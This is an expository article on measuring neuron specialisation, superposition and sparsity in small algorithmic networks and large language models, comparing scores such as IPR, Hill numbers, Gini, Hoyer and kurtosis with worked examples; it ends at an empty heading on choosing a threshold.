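# Measuring specialisation and feature sparsity in small algorithmic networks and large language models

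## What specialised, distributed and superposed mean in the two kinds of network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network by identifying what quantities it computes from its input and where it holds them. Researchers use many numerical scores to describe a network's internal parts. Some measure whether a single unit has a single job, while others measure how widely a network spreads one piece of information or how many pieces it packs into one layer. Most of these scores were developed either for tiny networks that learn an exactly defined task, such as clock arithmetic, or for large language models that learn from text. Researchers use the words "specialised", "distributed" and "superposed" loosely, so a score based on them may not mean the same thing in both settings.

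### Neurons, features and directions

A layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. The list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and each number is a coordinate of that point. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "neuron" only for coordinates that the architecture singles out, usually because an activation function acts on each coordinate separately. The most common such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The paper calls these coordinates a privileged basis. Where no such function acts, the coordinates are arbitrary. For example, if you multiply a word embedding by an invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the next layer's weights, the coordinates change but the outputs stay the same. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether one of those coordinates is interpretable.

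In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the neurons in this strict sense sit inside the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, after the activation function and before the weight matrix that produces the block's output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed how much this position matters. They searched the language model Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, meaning subsets of units that suffice for one behaviour, in this case making a verb agree with its subject. Circuits built from MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the outputs of the same blocks, where the last weight matrix has already mixed the coordinates.

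A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". That is vague, and Elhage and colleagues concede as much: they offer three working definitions and commit to none. What most researchers share is a model of how features sit in a layer. Each feature i has a value fᵢ on a given input and a fixed direction wᵢ in activation space, and the activation vector h is the weighted sum

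h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

for d features in a layer of m dimensions. The features themselves may be complicated functions of the input; only the step from features to activations has to be linear. The model does not obviously cover everything. Days of the week and months of the year form circles in some language models, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, treat it as an open dispute whether such a circle is one two-dimensional feature or several ordinary ones squeezed together.

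A neuron is specialised, or monosemantic, if its activity depends mainly on one feature, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. A feature has a distributed representation when many neurons encode it together.

### The two kinds of network

The best-studied small algorithmic network adds numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It soon answered all of those correctly but did badly on the rest. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. This late jump is called grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported it on small algorithmic datasets, and Liu, Michaud and Tegmark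 (2022), in *Omnigrok*, later induced it on tasks with images, language and molecules. Nanda and colleagues also found that the trained network adds by turning each number into sines and cosines at five frequencies and combining them with trigonometric identities.

Sparse parity is simpler still. The input is a string of 40 entries, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of three of them, whose positions the network has to learn. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on this task and saw grokking again. They then removed neurons, starting with those that had the weakest incoming weights, until the predictions changed. In five runs, the remaining networks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Researchers also train small networks to sort short lists. Some skip training and compile a program directly into a network's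 weights, so they know where every variable is represented.

Even a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, has 239,616 MLP neurons by the count in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), 468 times as many as the modular-addition network. The lack of a feature list is a more awkward difference than scale. The designer of a parity task can write down what a network must track to solve it, but no such list exists for a model that predicts the next word of arbitrary text. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons matching one clean feature seem to be rare in language models.

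### Three questions and a rotation

Discussions of specialisation often conflate three questions: whether a neuron responds to only one feature, whether one neuron carries the whole of a feature, and whether there are more features than dimensions. These questions can have different answers, even with only two neurons.

Take two features and two neurons, and let the first neuron equal f₁ and the second f₂. The feature directions are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both neurons are specialised. Now turn the whole code by 45 degrees. The directions become (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, and the neurons read

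h₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and h₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

Both neurons now respond to both features, so anyone inspecting them individually would call them polysemantic. But the inner product of the two directions is still (−1 + 1)/2 = 0, so the features do not interfere and are not superposed. A linear readout recovers them perfectly: f₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and f₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that polysemanticity depends on the choice of coordinates, whereas rotation does not change the overlap between directions.

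With real neurons, however, a ReLU acting on the rotated code sets negative values of h₁ to zero, which makes some inputs indistinguishable. For example, f = (1, 1) and f = (0, 2) both give (0, √2). The unrotated code loses nothing as long as the features are non-negative. In this sense, an activation function favours features that line up with neurons, but Elhage and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee this alignment.

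Features can also be superposed without being distributed, even in a single neuron. If the neuron's activation is h = f₁ − f₂, the first feature raises it and the second lowers it. Neither feature is distributed, because each is represented by only that neuron. But the neuron is polysemantic, and the features are superposed because there are two of them in one dimension.

The modular-addition network shows a third pattern. Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of its 512 neurons (84.6%) have more than 85% of their variance explained by a single frequency, so most neurons are specialised. But 44 of those neurons share frequency 14, so that frequency is distributed across them. The output weights read the neurons along only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and 512 dimensions have ample room for ten features without superposition. Discarding everything outside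 those ten directions halved the network's loss, while keeping only what lies outside them raised the loss above that of a uniform guess.

| Code | One feature per neuron? | One neuron per feature? | More features than dimensions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features on two neuron axes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same code turned by 45 degrees | No | No | No |
| Two features with opposite signs on one neuron | No | Yes | Yes |
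| Modular addition, counting frequencies as features | Mostly | No | No |

The condition in the last row matters because someone who counts the cosine and the sine of a frequency as two features may well find many of the same neurons mixed, since the neurons of the frequency-14 group feed both. Sparse parity has the same ambiguity. Merrill and colleagues suspect that their eight-neuron networks use one neuron for each of the eight possible patterns of the three relevant entries. Such a neuron depends on three features if each entry counts as a feature, but on only one if each pattern does. Even when the task is fully known, a specialisation score depends on which features the researcher chooses to count.

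### What counts as superposition

Elhage and colleagues use the word for any representation with more features than dimensions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a stricter definition, which Shi and colleagues adopt. It has two conditions. A set of features is in superposition if

1. every feature in the set has a direction with a non-zero inner product with the direction of some other feature in the set (overlap), and
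2. one decoder, that is, one function from activations back to feature values, reads every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance ε (recoverability).

The measure of reading is the share of a feature's variance that the decoder's estimate f̂ᵢ accounts for,

R²ᵢ = 1 − E[(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²] / Var[fᵢ],

which has to reach at least 1 − ε. The overlap condition rules out the rotated code. Recoverability rules out a heap of directions from which nobody could get the values back.

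How well the one-neuron code h = f₁ − f₂ represents two features depends on the decoder used to read it. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. ReLU(h) then recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, except when both features occur together and cancel. Shi and colleagues calculate the score as R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.89 when p is 0.1 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. The best linear decoder scores at most 0.5, however rare the features are, so a researcher who tests this code with a linear probe will conclude that the features are half missing. Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish linear superposition, where a linear decoder suffices, from non-linear superposition. The linear kind can arise when features are correlated, because the overlap then helps the reconstruction.

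Read literally, the overlap condition is very weak. Trained weights almost never produce an inner product of exactly zero, so nearly any set of features in a trained network will meet it, including ten features in 512 dimensions. Shi and colleagues define the packing degree as the largest number of features that one decoder of a given type can read together, under the same two conditions, divided by the number of dimensions. A code with orthogonal directions cannot have a packing degree above 1. Elhage and colleagues had in mind this property of having more readable features than dimensions, which is much harder to demonstrate than a non-zero inner product.

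Superposition is one explanation of polysemantic neurons, and its popularity makes the two easy to confuse. Shi and colleagues list other explanations, noting that a rotation will also produce polysemantic neurons and that they appear even in models with spare capacity. They also cite a 2021 experiment in which random directions showed coherent themes in their top-activating examples about as often as neurons did, so some of the apparent patterns may not mean much. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained language model, so counting polysemantic neurons does not measure superposition.

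### Sparsity of what?

"Sparse" has at least three meanings in this literature. Activation sparsity is how rarely a neuron is active across inputs. Feature sparsity, in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, is the probability that a feature is zero. Weight sparsity is the share of a network's weights that are zero.

Feature sparsity, activation sparsity and weight sparsity can differ widely in the same network. If a neuron fires whenever any of 50 independent features is present, and each is present on 1% of inputs, the features are very sparse but the neuron is active on 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of inputs. In the ideal form of the eight-neuron solution to sparse parity, each neuron needs non-zero weights to only 3 of the 40 entries, so 92.5% of its incoming weights are zero. It fires on one of eight equally likely patterns, so it is inactive 87.5% of the time. The entries are always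 +1 or −1, so they have no feature sparsity.

Merrill and colleagues use "effective sparsity" to mean the number of neurons left after pruning, so a lower figure means a sparser network. When Nanda and colleagues describe their network as growing sparser during grokking, they mean that its weights concentrate on fewer frequencies, which can happen without any weight reaching zero.

### Sparse autoencoders

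When features are unknown and may outnumber the dimensions, classical tools such as principal component analysis fall short, because they return at most one direction per dimension. The usual substitute is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller model that researchers train on the activations of the first. Given an activation vector h, an SAE computes

z = σ(Uh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c,

where U, b, D and c are learned and σ is a function, such as ReLU, that sets many entries to zero. The vector z is much longer than h. Training pushes the reconstruction ĥ towards h while holding most of z at zero, so that each activation vector becomes a sum of a few columns of D. Those columns form the dictionary; each is a candidate feature direction, and the matching entry of z is a latent. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for instance, the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B are the ones with close to 100 active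 latents at a time. They do not rebuild the activations perfectly, and the experimenters add the leftover error back in so that the model's outputs stay the same. The length of z is a setting that the researcher picks. It says nothing about how many features the network has, and whether a given latent matches a feature at all is a separate matter that needs its own evidence.

### Testing where the answer is known

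Small algorithmic networks are useful for checking a score for specialisation before applying it to a language model, where there is no known answer to compare it with. In modular addition, for example, all 12,769 inputs fit in one table and the algorithm is known. But a score that works on a small network may not work on a language model. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models, and Nanda and colleagues say that their measures are specific to small networks on one task.

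Small networks can also be hard to interpret. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) uses toy tasks whose useful features are known, so that monosemanticity is easy to measure. Networks with more neurons per layer were more monosemantic. For some initialisations, a higher learning rate also increased monosemanticity and slightly lowered the loss, so a specialisation score partly reflects the training setup. The experimenters could not work out the algorithm used by the most polysemantic of these networks, although they knew the features.

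The contrast between tidy small networks and tangled language models is also less sharp than commonly assumed. Using a better method for ranking units, Arora and colleagues reached near-perfect scores on subject-verb agreement with about 200 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit as small as those they could build from SAE latents. This result concerns how many neurons a behaviour needs, and each of the 200 could still respond to several unrelated things in other texts.

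Prieto and colleagues studied a case between toy models and language models. They trained an autoencoder to compress lists recording which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The features are the words, so they are known, but their correlations come from real writing. In the standard toy models, features are independent and their directions spread out to keep interference low. In the autoencoder, under tight compression or with weight decay (a training penalty on large weights), the directions of related words clustered, and those of the twelve months formed a circle. Researchers had already seen both patterns in language models, but the standard toy models had not predicted them.

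## Formulas for how concentrated a set of numbers is

A researcher can measure how strongly one neuron responds to each of several features, to see whether the neuron is specialised, or how much each neuron contributes to one feature, to see how widely the network spreads it. Both methods produce a list of non-negative numbers, and most of the scores in use measure how unequal those numbers are. A list is concentrated, or sparse, if a few entries make up most of the total, and spread out if the entries are about equal.

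### Six formulas and one example

A list c₁, …, c_N has width N. Dividing each entry by the total gives the shares pᵢ = cᵢ / (c₁ + … + c_N), which add up to 1. For example, the list (7, 1, 1, 1) has shares (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). A list of zeros has no shares, so a neuron that never fires gets no score from most of these formulas.

**L0** is the number of non-zero entries, here 4. Hurley and Rickard (2008) point out in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* that L0 counts an infinitesimally small value as much as a large one, which makes it unusable on noisy data. The common fix is to count only entries above a threshold, but then the result depends on the threshold.

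**The inverse participation ratio** (IPR) is the sum of the squared shares,

IPR = Σ pᵢ²,

which is 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52 in the example. It ranges from 1/N, when all entries are equal, to 1, when one entry holds everything. Its reciprocal, 1/IPR, is about 1.92.

**The exponential of the entropy** is e^H, where

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and zero shares contribute nothing. Here H is about 0.94 and e^H about 2.56.

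**The Gini coefficient**, which economists use for inequality of wealth, adds up the differences between all ordered pairs of shares:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |pᵢ − pⱼ| / 2N.

In the example, two shares differ only when one is the large share and the other is a small one. There are six such pairs, counting both orders, and each differs by 0.6, so G = 3.6/8 = 0.45. G is 0 when all entries are equal and 1 − 1/N when one entry holds the whole total.

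**The Hoyer measure** starts from the sum of the entries divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. That ratio equals 1/√IPR and runs from 1 to √N. Hoyer rescales it to run from 0 for equal entries to 1 for a single non-zero entry:

Hoyer = (√N − 1/√IPR) / (√N − 1).

The example gives (2 − 1.39)/(2 − 1) = 0.61. At a fixed width, Hoyer and IPR always rank lists in the same order.

**Kurtosis** is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean μ, divided by the square of the average squared distance:

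kurtosis = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − μ)⁴ / [(1/N) Σ (cᵢ − μ)²]².

Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and larger when a few values lie far from the rest. It is 2.33 for the example. Hurley and Rickard use the name for a simpler quantity, κ₄ = Σ cᵢ⁴ / (Σ cᵢ²)², which does not subtract the mean or average over N. This quantity is 0.89 for the example.

### Hill numbers

L0, e^H and 1/IPR are members of one family, which the ecologist Mark Hill introduced in 1973 to measure the diversity of species. In his setting, pᵢ is the share of individuals that belong to species i. The Hill number of order q is

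D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)),

where the sum runs over the non-zero shares.

At q = 0 every non-zero share becomes 1, so D₀ is L0. At q = 2 the outer exponent is −1, so D₂ is 1/IPR. At q = 1 the outer exponent is undefined, but D_q has a limit, which we can find from its logarithm, ln D_q = ln(Σ pᵢ^q) / (1 − q). The numerator and denominator both go to 0 as q approaches 1, so by L'Hôpital's rule the limit of ln D_q is the ratio of their derivatives at q = 1, (Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / (−1). This equals H, so D₁ is e^H.

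If n entries have equal shares, Σ pᵢ^q is n × (1/n)^q = n^(1−q), and D_q is n at every order. This is why ecologists call Hill numbers effective numbers. As *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* explains, a community with D_q = u is as diverse, at that order, as an idealised one with u equally abundant species. *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity* lists other names for the same formulas, such as the Hannah–Kay indices in economics, perplexity (order 1) and the effective number of parties in political science (order 2).

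The lower the order, the more small shares count. For any list, D₀ ≥ D₁ ≥ D₂, with equality only if all the non-zero shares are equal. *Beyond species-area curves* (2026) notes Hill's explanation, which is that the three numbers are the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of the values 1/pᵢ, each weighted by pᵢ, and these means always fall in that order. Noise therefore inflates the lower-order measures more. If the example list gains 96 entries that should be zero but have a value of 0.0001 on the scale of the shares, L0 rises from 4 to 100, e^H from 2.56 to 2.80, and 1/IPR from 1.92 to 1.96.

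The choice of order can also change which of two lists ranks as more concentrated. Two equal shares, (0.5, 0.5), have an effective number of 2 at every order. The example list is more spread out than this pair by e^H (2.56 against 2) but more concentrated by 1/IPR (1.92 against 2).

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) apply e^H to the latents of sparse autoencoders and argue that order 1 is the principled choice. Their reasons include that entropy adds up over independent lists, changes continuously and is largest when the shares are equal, but the logarithm of 1/IPR also has these three properties. Their case for order 1 therefore rests mainly on a result from coding theory, that entropy gives the shortest average length of a code for the distribution. This result does not settle whether code length is the right measure for a network's features.

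### Shares of what?

Network activations and weights can be negative, so researchers have to make them non-negative before applying any of these formulas. They can take magnitudes or squares, and this choice often affects the result more than the choice of formula does.

Bereska and colleagues compute shares from magnitudes. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, compute them from squared Fourier coefficients. Their inverse participation ratio (IPR) for coefficients ν is (‖ν‖₄/‖ν‖₂)⁴ = Σν⁴/(Σν²)², which is identical to Hurley and Rickard's κ₄. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, square the Fourier coefficients before applying the same formula, so their shares are proportional to fourth powers.

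For coefficients of size 7, 1, 1 and 1, these three conventions give:

| Shares proportional to | Largest share | IPR | 1/IPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitudes | 0.70 | 0.52 | 1.92 |
| Squares | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Fourth powers | 0.999 | 0.998 | 1.00 |

The same four numbers can amount to nearly two effective components or just one, depending on the power to which the coefficients are raised. IPR values from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same power.

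Whether a graph shows IPR or its reciprocal also affects how sudden a change looks. Hurley and Rickard tested their measures on lists of zeros and ones and found that κ₄ hardly moved until the lists were already very sparse, then rose sharply. This happens because κ₄ is 1/n for a list with n ones among 100 entries, so it is 0.02 for 50 ones, 0.1 for 10 and 1 for a single one. The Gini coefficient of the same lists is 1 − n/100, which rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99. A sudden jump in IPR during training can therefore accompany a steady fall in the effective number.

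### Adding zeros and making copies

Networks of different widths give lists of different lengths, and a list can get longer without any obvious change in how concentrated it is. This can happen by padding the list with zeros, or by splitting every entry into two equal halves, which doubles the length but keeps the total the same. The results for the example list are as follows.

| Score | Original list | With 96 zeros added | With every entry split in two |
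|---|---|---|---|
| Width N | 4 | 100 | 8 |
| L0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Exponential of the entropy | 2.56 | 2.56 | 5.12 |
| 1/IPR | 1.92 | 1.92 | 3.85 |
| Gini | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Hoyer | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Kurtosis | 2.33 | 87.2 | 2.33 |
| κ₄ | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.44 |

Zeros don't affect the Hill numbers because a zero share adds nothing to the sum. Splitting each share into two equal halves turns Σ pᵢ^q into 2 × Σ (pᵢ/2)^q = 2^(1−q) Σ pᵢ^q, and the outer exponent turns the factor 2^(1−q) into 2, so every Hill number doubles. Ecologists consider this desirable and call it the replication principle. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* explains that diversity should double when you pool two collections that have equal distributions but no species in common. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a book on the mathematics of such measures, proves that Hill numbers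 of every order obey the principle.

Gini and the textbook kurtosis depend only on the proportion of entries at each value, with values measured relative to the mean. Copying doesn't change those proportions, but padding changes them a lot. Hoyer changes in both cases, and repeated copying would lower it from 0.61 towards 0.31.

You can make either change to a real network without affecting its output. Adding neurons that never fire pads the list of activations with zeros. To copy the list, you can replace each neuron with two that have the same incoming weights as the original and outgoing weights half as large. Because the output stays the same in both cases, researchers cannot use it to decide which operation should leave the score unchanged.

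### Hurley and Rickard's six criteria

To choose a measure, Hurley and Rickard asked how a sparsity score should behave. Two of their six criteria come from earlier work on sparsity. The other four come from the economics of inequality and date back to Hugh Dalton's work in 1920. The criteria are named as if the entries were people's wealth, and a higher score means a sparser list.

- *Robin Hood*: moving some wealth from a richer person to a poorer one, without making the rich one the poorer of the two, lowers the score.
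- *Scaling*: multiplying everyone's wealth by the same factor changes nothing.
- *Rising Tide*: giving everyone the same extra amount lowers the score, unless all were equal to begin with.
- *Cloning*: combining the population with an identical twin population changes nothing.
- *Bill Gates*: once one person is rich enough, making that person richer still raises the score.
- *Babies*: adding people with no wealth raises the score.

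Of the fifteen measures Hurley and Rickard tested, only Gini met all six criteria. Hoyer came second, failing only Cloning. Most of the measures failed Cloning, which Hurley and Rickard call "somewhat controversial". The table below gives their results for the measures relevant here, with one correction. The last two rows follow from the formulas and are not in their paper.

| Measure | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
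|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of zeros (their version of L0) | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| κ₄ | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| √IPR | Yes | Yes | Yes (corrected) | No | Yes | No |
| Hoyer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gini | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| −e^H | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 1 − (e^H or 1/IPR)/N | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The correction concerns √IPR, which Hurley and Rickard write as ℓ²/ℓ¹. They conclude that it fails Rising Tide, but their inequality reduces to (Σcᵢ)² < N Σcᵢ², which is true of any unequal list, so √IPR passes. This agrees with their table, where Hoyer passes, because Hoyer rises exactly when √IPR does at a fixed width. They also mark a normalised entropy as failing all six criteria, including Scaling, but their printed definition uses shares, which don't change when every entry is multiplied by the same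 factor. The row for −e^H replaces that result.

κ₄ fails Robin Hood because it works with squares. Moving 0.01 from the middle entry of (0.3, 1, 2) to the smallest makes the list more equal but raises κ₄ slightly, from 0.656 to 0.659. If the wealth in question is the squared entries, so that the transfer moves squared amounts, κ₄ passes.

Hurley and Rickard also proved that the criteria are not independent. Any measure that satisfies Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning must satisfy Babies too. A short list is enough to show the idea:

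1. Start with (3, 1) and clone it to get (3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1). By Cloning, the score is unchanged.
2. Take everything from the last pair and divide it between the matching entries of the other two pairs, which gives (4.5, 1.5, 4.5, 1.5, 0, 0). These are Robin Hood transfers in reverse, so the score rises.
3. Multiply by 2/3 to get (3, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0). By Scaling, the score is unchanged.
4. This list is two clones of (3, 1, 0), so by Cloning it has the same score as (3, 1, 0).

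Adding a zero to (3, 1) therefore raises the score, so no measure that satisfies Robin Hood and Scaling can be unaffected by both padding and copying. A researcher who wants a score that "does not depend on width" has to choose which of the two should leave the score unchanged.

Even when the width is fixed, the criteria do not determine whether to use Gini or Hoyer. Hurley and Rickard note that both measures then satisfy every criterion that still applies. However, the two can rank the same vectors differently: (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) is sparser than (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) by Gini (0.50 against 0.45) but less sparse by Hoyer (0.59 against 0.61).

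### Dividing by width

Researchers often divide an effective number by the width to try to make networks of different sizes comparable. In the example, 1/IPR divided by width is 1.92/4 = 0.48 for the original list, 1.92/100 = 0.019 after padding, and 3.85/8 = 0.48 after copying. For the exponential of the entropy, the corresponding values are 0.64, 0.026 and 0.64. Dividing by width makes the score invariant to copying instead of to added zeros, which is also how Gini behaves.

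Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, made this exchange deliberately. They wanted to compare the sparsity of models with different numbers of weights, and their PQ Index satisfies all six criteria. In its simplest form it equals

1 − √((1/IPR)/N),

which is 0.31 for the example list, 0.86 after padding and 0.31 after copying. They explain that the factor containing N is there to satisfy Cloning. So Gini's perfect record depends less on anything peculiar to Gini than on how it treats width, and an effective number divided by width does equally well.

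Conversely, Gini can be converted into an effective number, N(1 − G). This is 2.2 for the original list, 2.2 after padding and 4.4 after copying, and it equals n when n entries share the total equally.

Hurley and Rickard justify Cloning by arguing that a score should converge as more values are drawn from the same distribution. This argument suits a list that is a sample, such as one neuron's activations on randomly chosen inputs, where doubling the number of inputs should not double the score. It is weaker for a complete list of the neurons in a layer, because a researcher may well want to know how many neurons carry a feature, regardless of how many others are idle.

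The two conventions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same networks. Suppose a feature has an effective number of 40 neurons in a layer of 512, and of 60 in a layer of 1,024. The effective number is higher in the wider network, so the feature is more spread out by that measure. As a fraction of the width, the effective number falls from 7.8% to 5.9%, so the feature is more concentrated by that measure. The conclusions differ in this way whenever the effective number grows by a smaller factor than the width. Anyone comparing networks of different widths therefore has to state whether the measure should stay the same when idle neurons are added or when the existing neurons are duplicated.

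Papers also divide the effective number by different quantities. Bereska and colleagues compute it over the latents of a sparse autoencoder but divide by the number of neurons in the layer rather than by the number of latents. Their ratio therefore stays the same when latents that never fire are added, but falls when idle neurons are added to the layer.

*The components of biodiversity, with a particular focus on phylogenetic information* defines an ecological evenness score as a Hill number divided by the number of species. If only species that are present count, the divisor is L0. For the example list, 1/IPR divided by L0 is 0.48 before and after both padding and copying. By Hurley and Rickard's theorem, the ratio then has to break another criterion, and it breaks Robin Hood. The list (0.5, 0.5, 0) has an evenness of 2/2 = 1, the highest possible, and moving a tiny part of one share to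 the empty entry lowers it to about 2/3, although the list has become more equal. Like L0, the ratio is also sensitive to noise, because even a tiny amount in the idle entries changes the divisor.

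## How often neurons are active

The easiest numbers to collect from a layer are its activations on a large set of inputs, which form a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. The share of non-zero entries in a column is how often that neuron is active, and the share in a row is how much of the layer is active on that input. Kurtosis also takes the size of the activations into account, and researchers usually compute it for one column at a time. These scores don't require a list of features, so they are easy to apply to a language model, but for the same reason they don't measure specialisation, which is a relation between a neuron and features.

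Averaged over the whole table, the two shares are equal, but layers with the same average can behave very differently. If 3% of the entries are non-zero, every neuron may be active on 3% of inputs, or 3% of the neurons may always be active and the rest never. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) measured how often each neuron was active in T5-Base, a language model with ReLU neurons, using 409,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. In the first layer, about 93.5% of the neurons were active on fewer than 10% of tokens, a few were active on around half, and every neuron was active at least occasionally.

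### Specialised neurons with opposite scores

Take an idealised neuron from a network that adds modulo 113. Before the ReLU its value is cos(2πkn/113), where n is the sum of the two inputs modulo 113 and k is a fixed frequency. If frequencies count as features, this neuron is fully specialised. Over all input pairs, every n occurs equally often. The cosine is positive for 57 of the 113 values of n, so after the ReLU the neuron is active on 50.4% of inputs. Before the ReLU, its mean is 0, the mean of its square is 1/2 and the mean of its fourth power is 3/8, so

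kurtosis = (3/8) / (1/2)² = 1.5.

This is half the value for a Gaussian distribution. The choice of frequency k makes no difference because 113 is prime, so changing k only reorders the same 113 values.

Now take a neuron in a language model that equals 1 when a certain word is present and 0 otherwise. If the word makes up a share p of tokens, the neuron's variance is p(1 − p) and the average fourth power of its distance from the mean is p(1 − p)[1 − 3p(1 − p)]. Dividing this by the squared variance gives

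kurtosis = 1/[p(1 − p)] − 3.

For a word that makes up 1 in 1,000 tokens, that is 998. This neuron is exactly as specialised as the cosine neuron.

| Idealised neuron | Specialised? | Share of inputs on which it is active | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector for a property of half of all tokens | Yes | 50% | 1 |
| Cosine of one frequency | Yes | 50% after the ReLU | 1.5 before the ReLU |
| Sum of many small independent effects | No | 50% after the ReLU | About 3 before the ReLU |
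| Detector for one pattern of three entries in sparse parity | Yes | 12.5% | 6.1 |
| Detector for one word, 1 in 1,000 tokens | Yes | 0.1% | 998 |
| Detector for ten unrelated words, each 1 in 10,000 tokens | No | 0.1% | 998 |

The last two rows have the same scores, although one neuron has a single meaning and the other has ten. The thoroughly mixed neuron in the third row has a kurtosis between those of two specialised neurons, so no kurtosis cut-off can separate specialised neurons from the rest.

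Specialised neurons that are often active also exist in real language models. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examines OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. It reports neurons whose activity depends on a token's position in the text and little or not at all on its content. Some of these switch on and off repeatedly as the position advances, much like a cosine after a ReLU. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together cover every position.

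### Kurtosis as a clue

High kurtosis can still help researchers find interesting neurons in a language model. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 medium that started from different random weights. They used activations on 100 million tokens to look for neurons that had a close match in the other copies. As a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly rotating the neurons, and they called a neuron universal if its average best correlation beat the baseline by more than 0.5. In one copy, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed. These neurons had very high kurtosis before the activation function, while the others typically had a kurtosis of about 3. The universal neurons also usually had a clear interpretation on inspection.

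They expect monosemantic neurons to show this pattern of low values with rare large peaks. That is reasonable when the features are rare words or topics, but the evidence is indirect because it links kurtosis to agreement between models, not to the number of meanings a neuron has. By the same reasoning, the cosine neuron in modular addition would rank as less monosemantic than random noise.

Kurtosis figures from different papers may describe different kinds of values. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports values of 3.66 and 3.94 for GPT-2 activations on two text datasets. *CRANE* (2026), which looks for neurons that matter for one language in multilingual models, uses the kurtosis of a neuron's relevance scores across samples. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) computes the kurtosis of a neuron's effects across all words in the vocabulary, so a high value means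 that the neuron strongly affects only a few output words. It also subtracts 3, so a normal distribution scores 0.

Where in the layer researchers take the values also matters. If the values are normally distributed with mean 0, a ReLU replaces half of them with zeros, which raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 5.4 without making the neuron more specialised.

### Activation functions without exact zeros

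With a ReLU, "inactive" simply means exactly zero. Squared ReLU, which squares the positive values, has the same zeros. GELU and SiLU are smooth alternatives. SiLU, for example, is

SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x)),

which is slightly negative for negative x and zero only at x = 0. Almost no activation is exactly zero, so L0 would count nearly every neuron as active on every input.

Most current language models add a second complication. In a gated layer, a neuron's activation is the product

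aᵢ = uᵢ × σ(gᵢ),

where uᵢ and gᵢ are two different weighted sums of the layer's input and σ is usually SiLU or GELU. *Prox* (2026) describes the SiLU version, SwiGLU, as the most widely adopted, and lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it. Here even a strongly active neuron can have a negative value. In Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that a neuron's activations typically have a sharp peak at zero and long tails on both sides.

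The multiplication alone would produce some of that shape. The product of two independent, normally distributed variables with mean 0 has a kurtosis of 3 × 3 = 9. A gated neuron can therefore have a higher kurtosis than an ungated one without being more specialised.

GELU rarely outputs exactly zero, so Li and colleagues replaced it with ReLU in an image model to be able to count zeros. This lowered the model's accuracy only from 47.78% to 47.58%. Gurnee and colleagues kept GELU and counted how often its input was positive. They call this share "activation sparsity", so a higher value in their paper means a more active neuron.

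### Choosing a threshold

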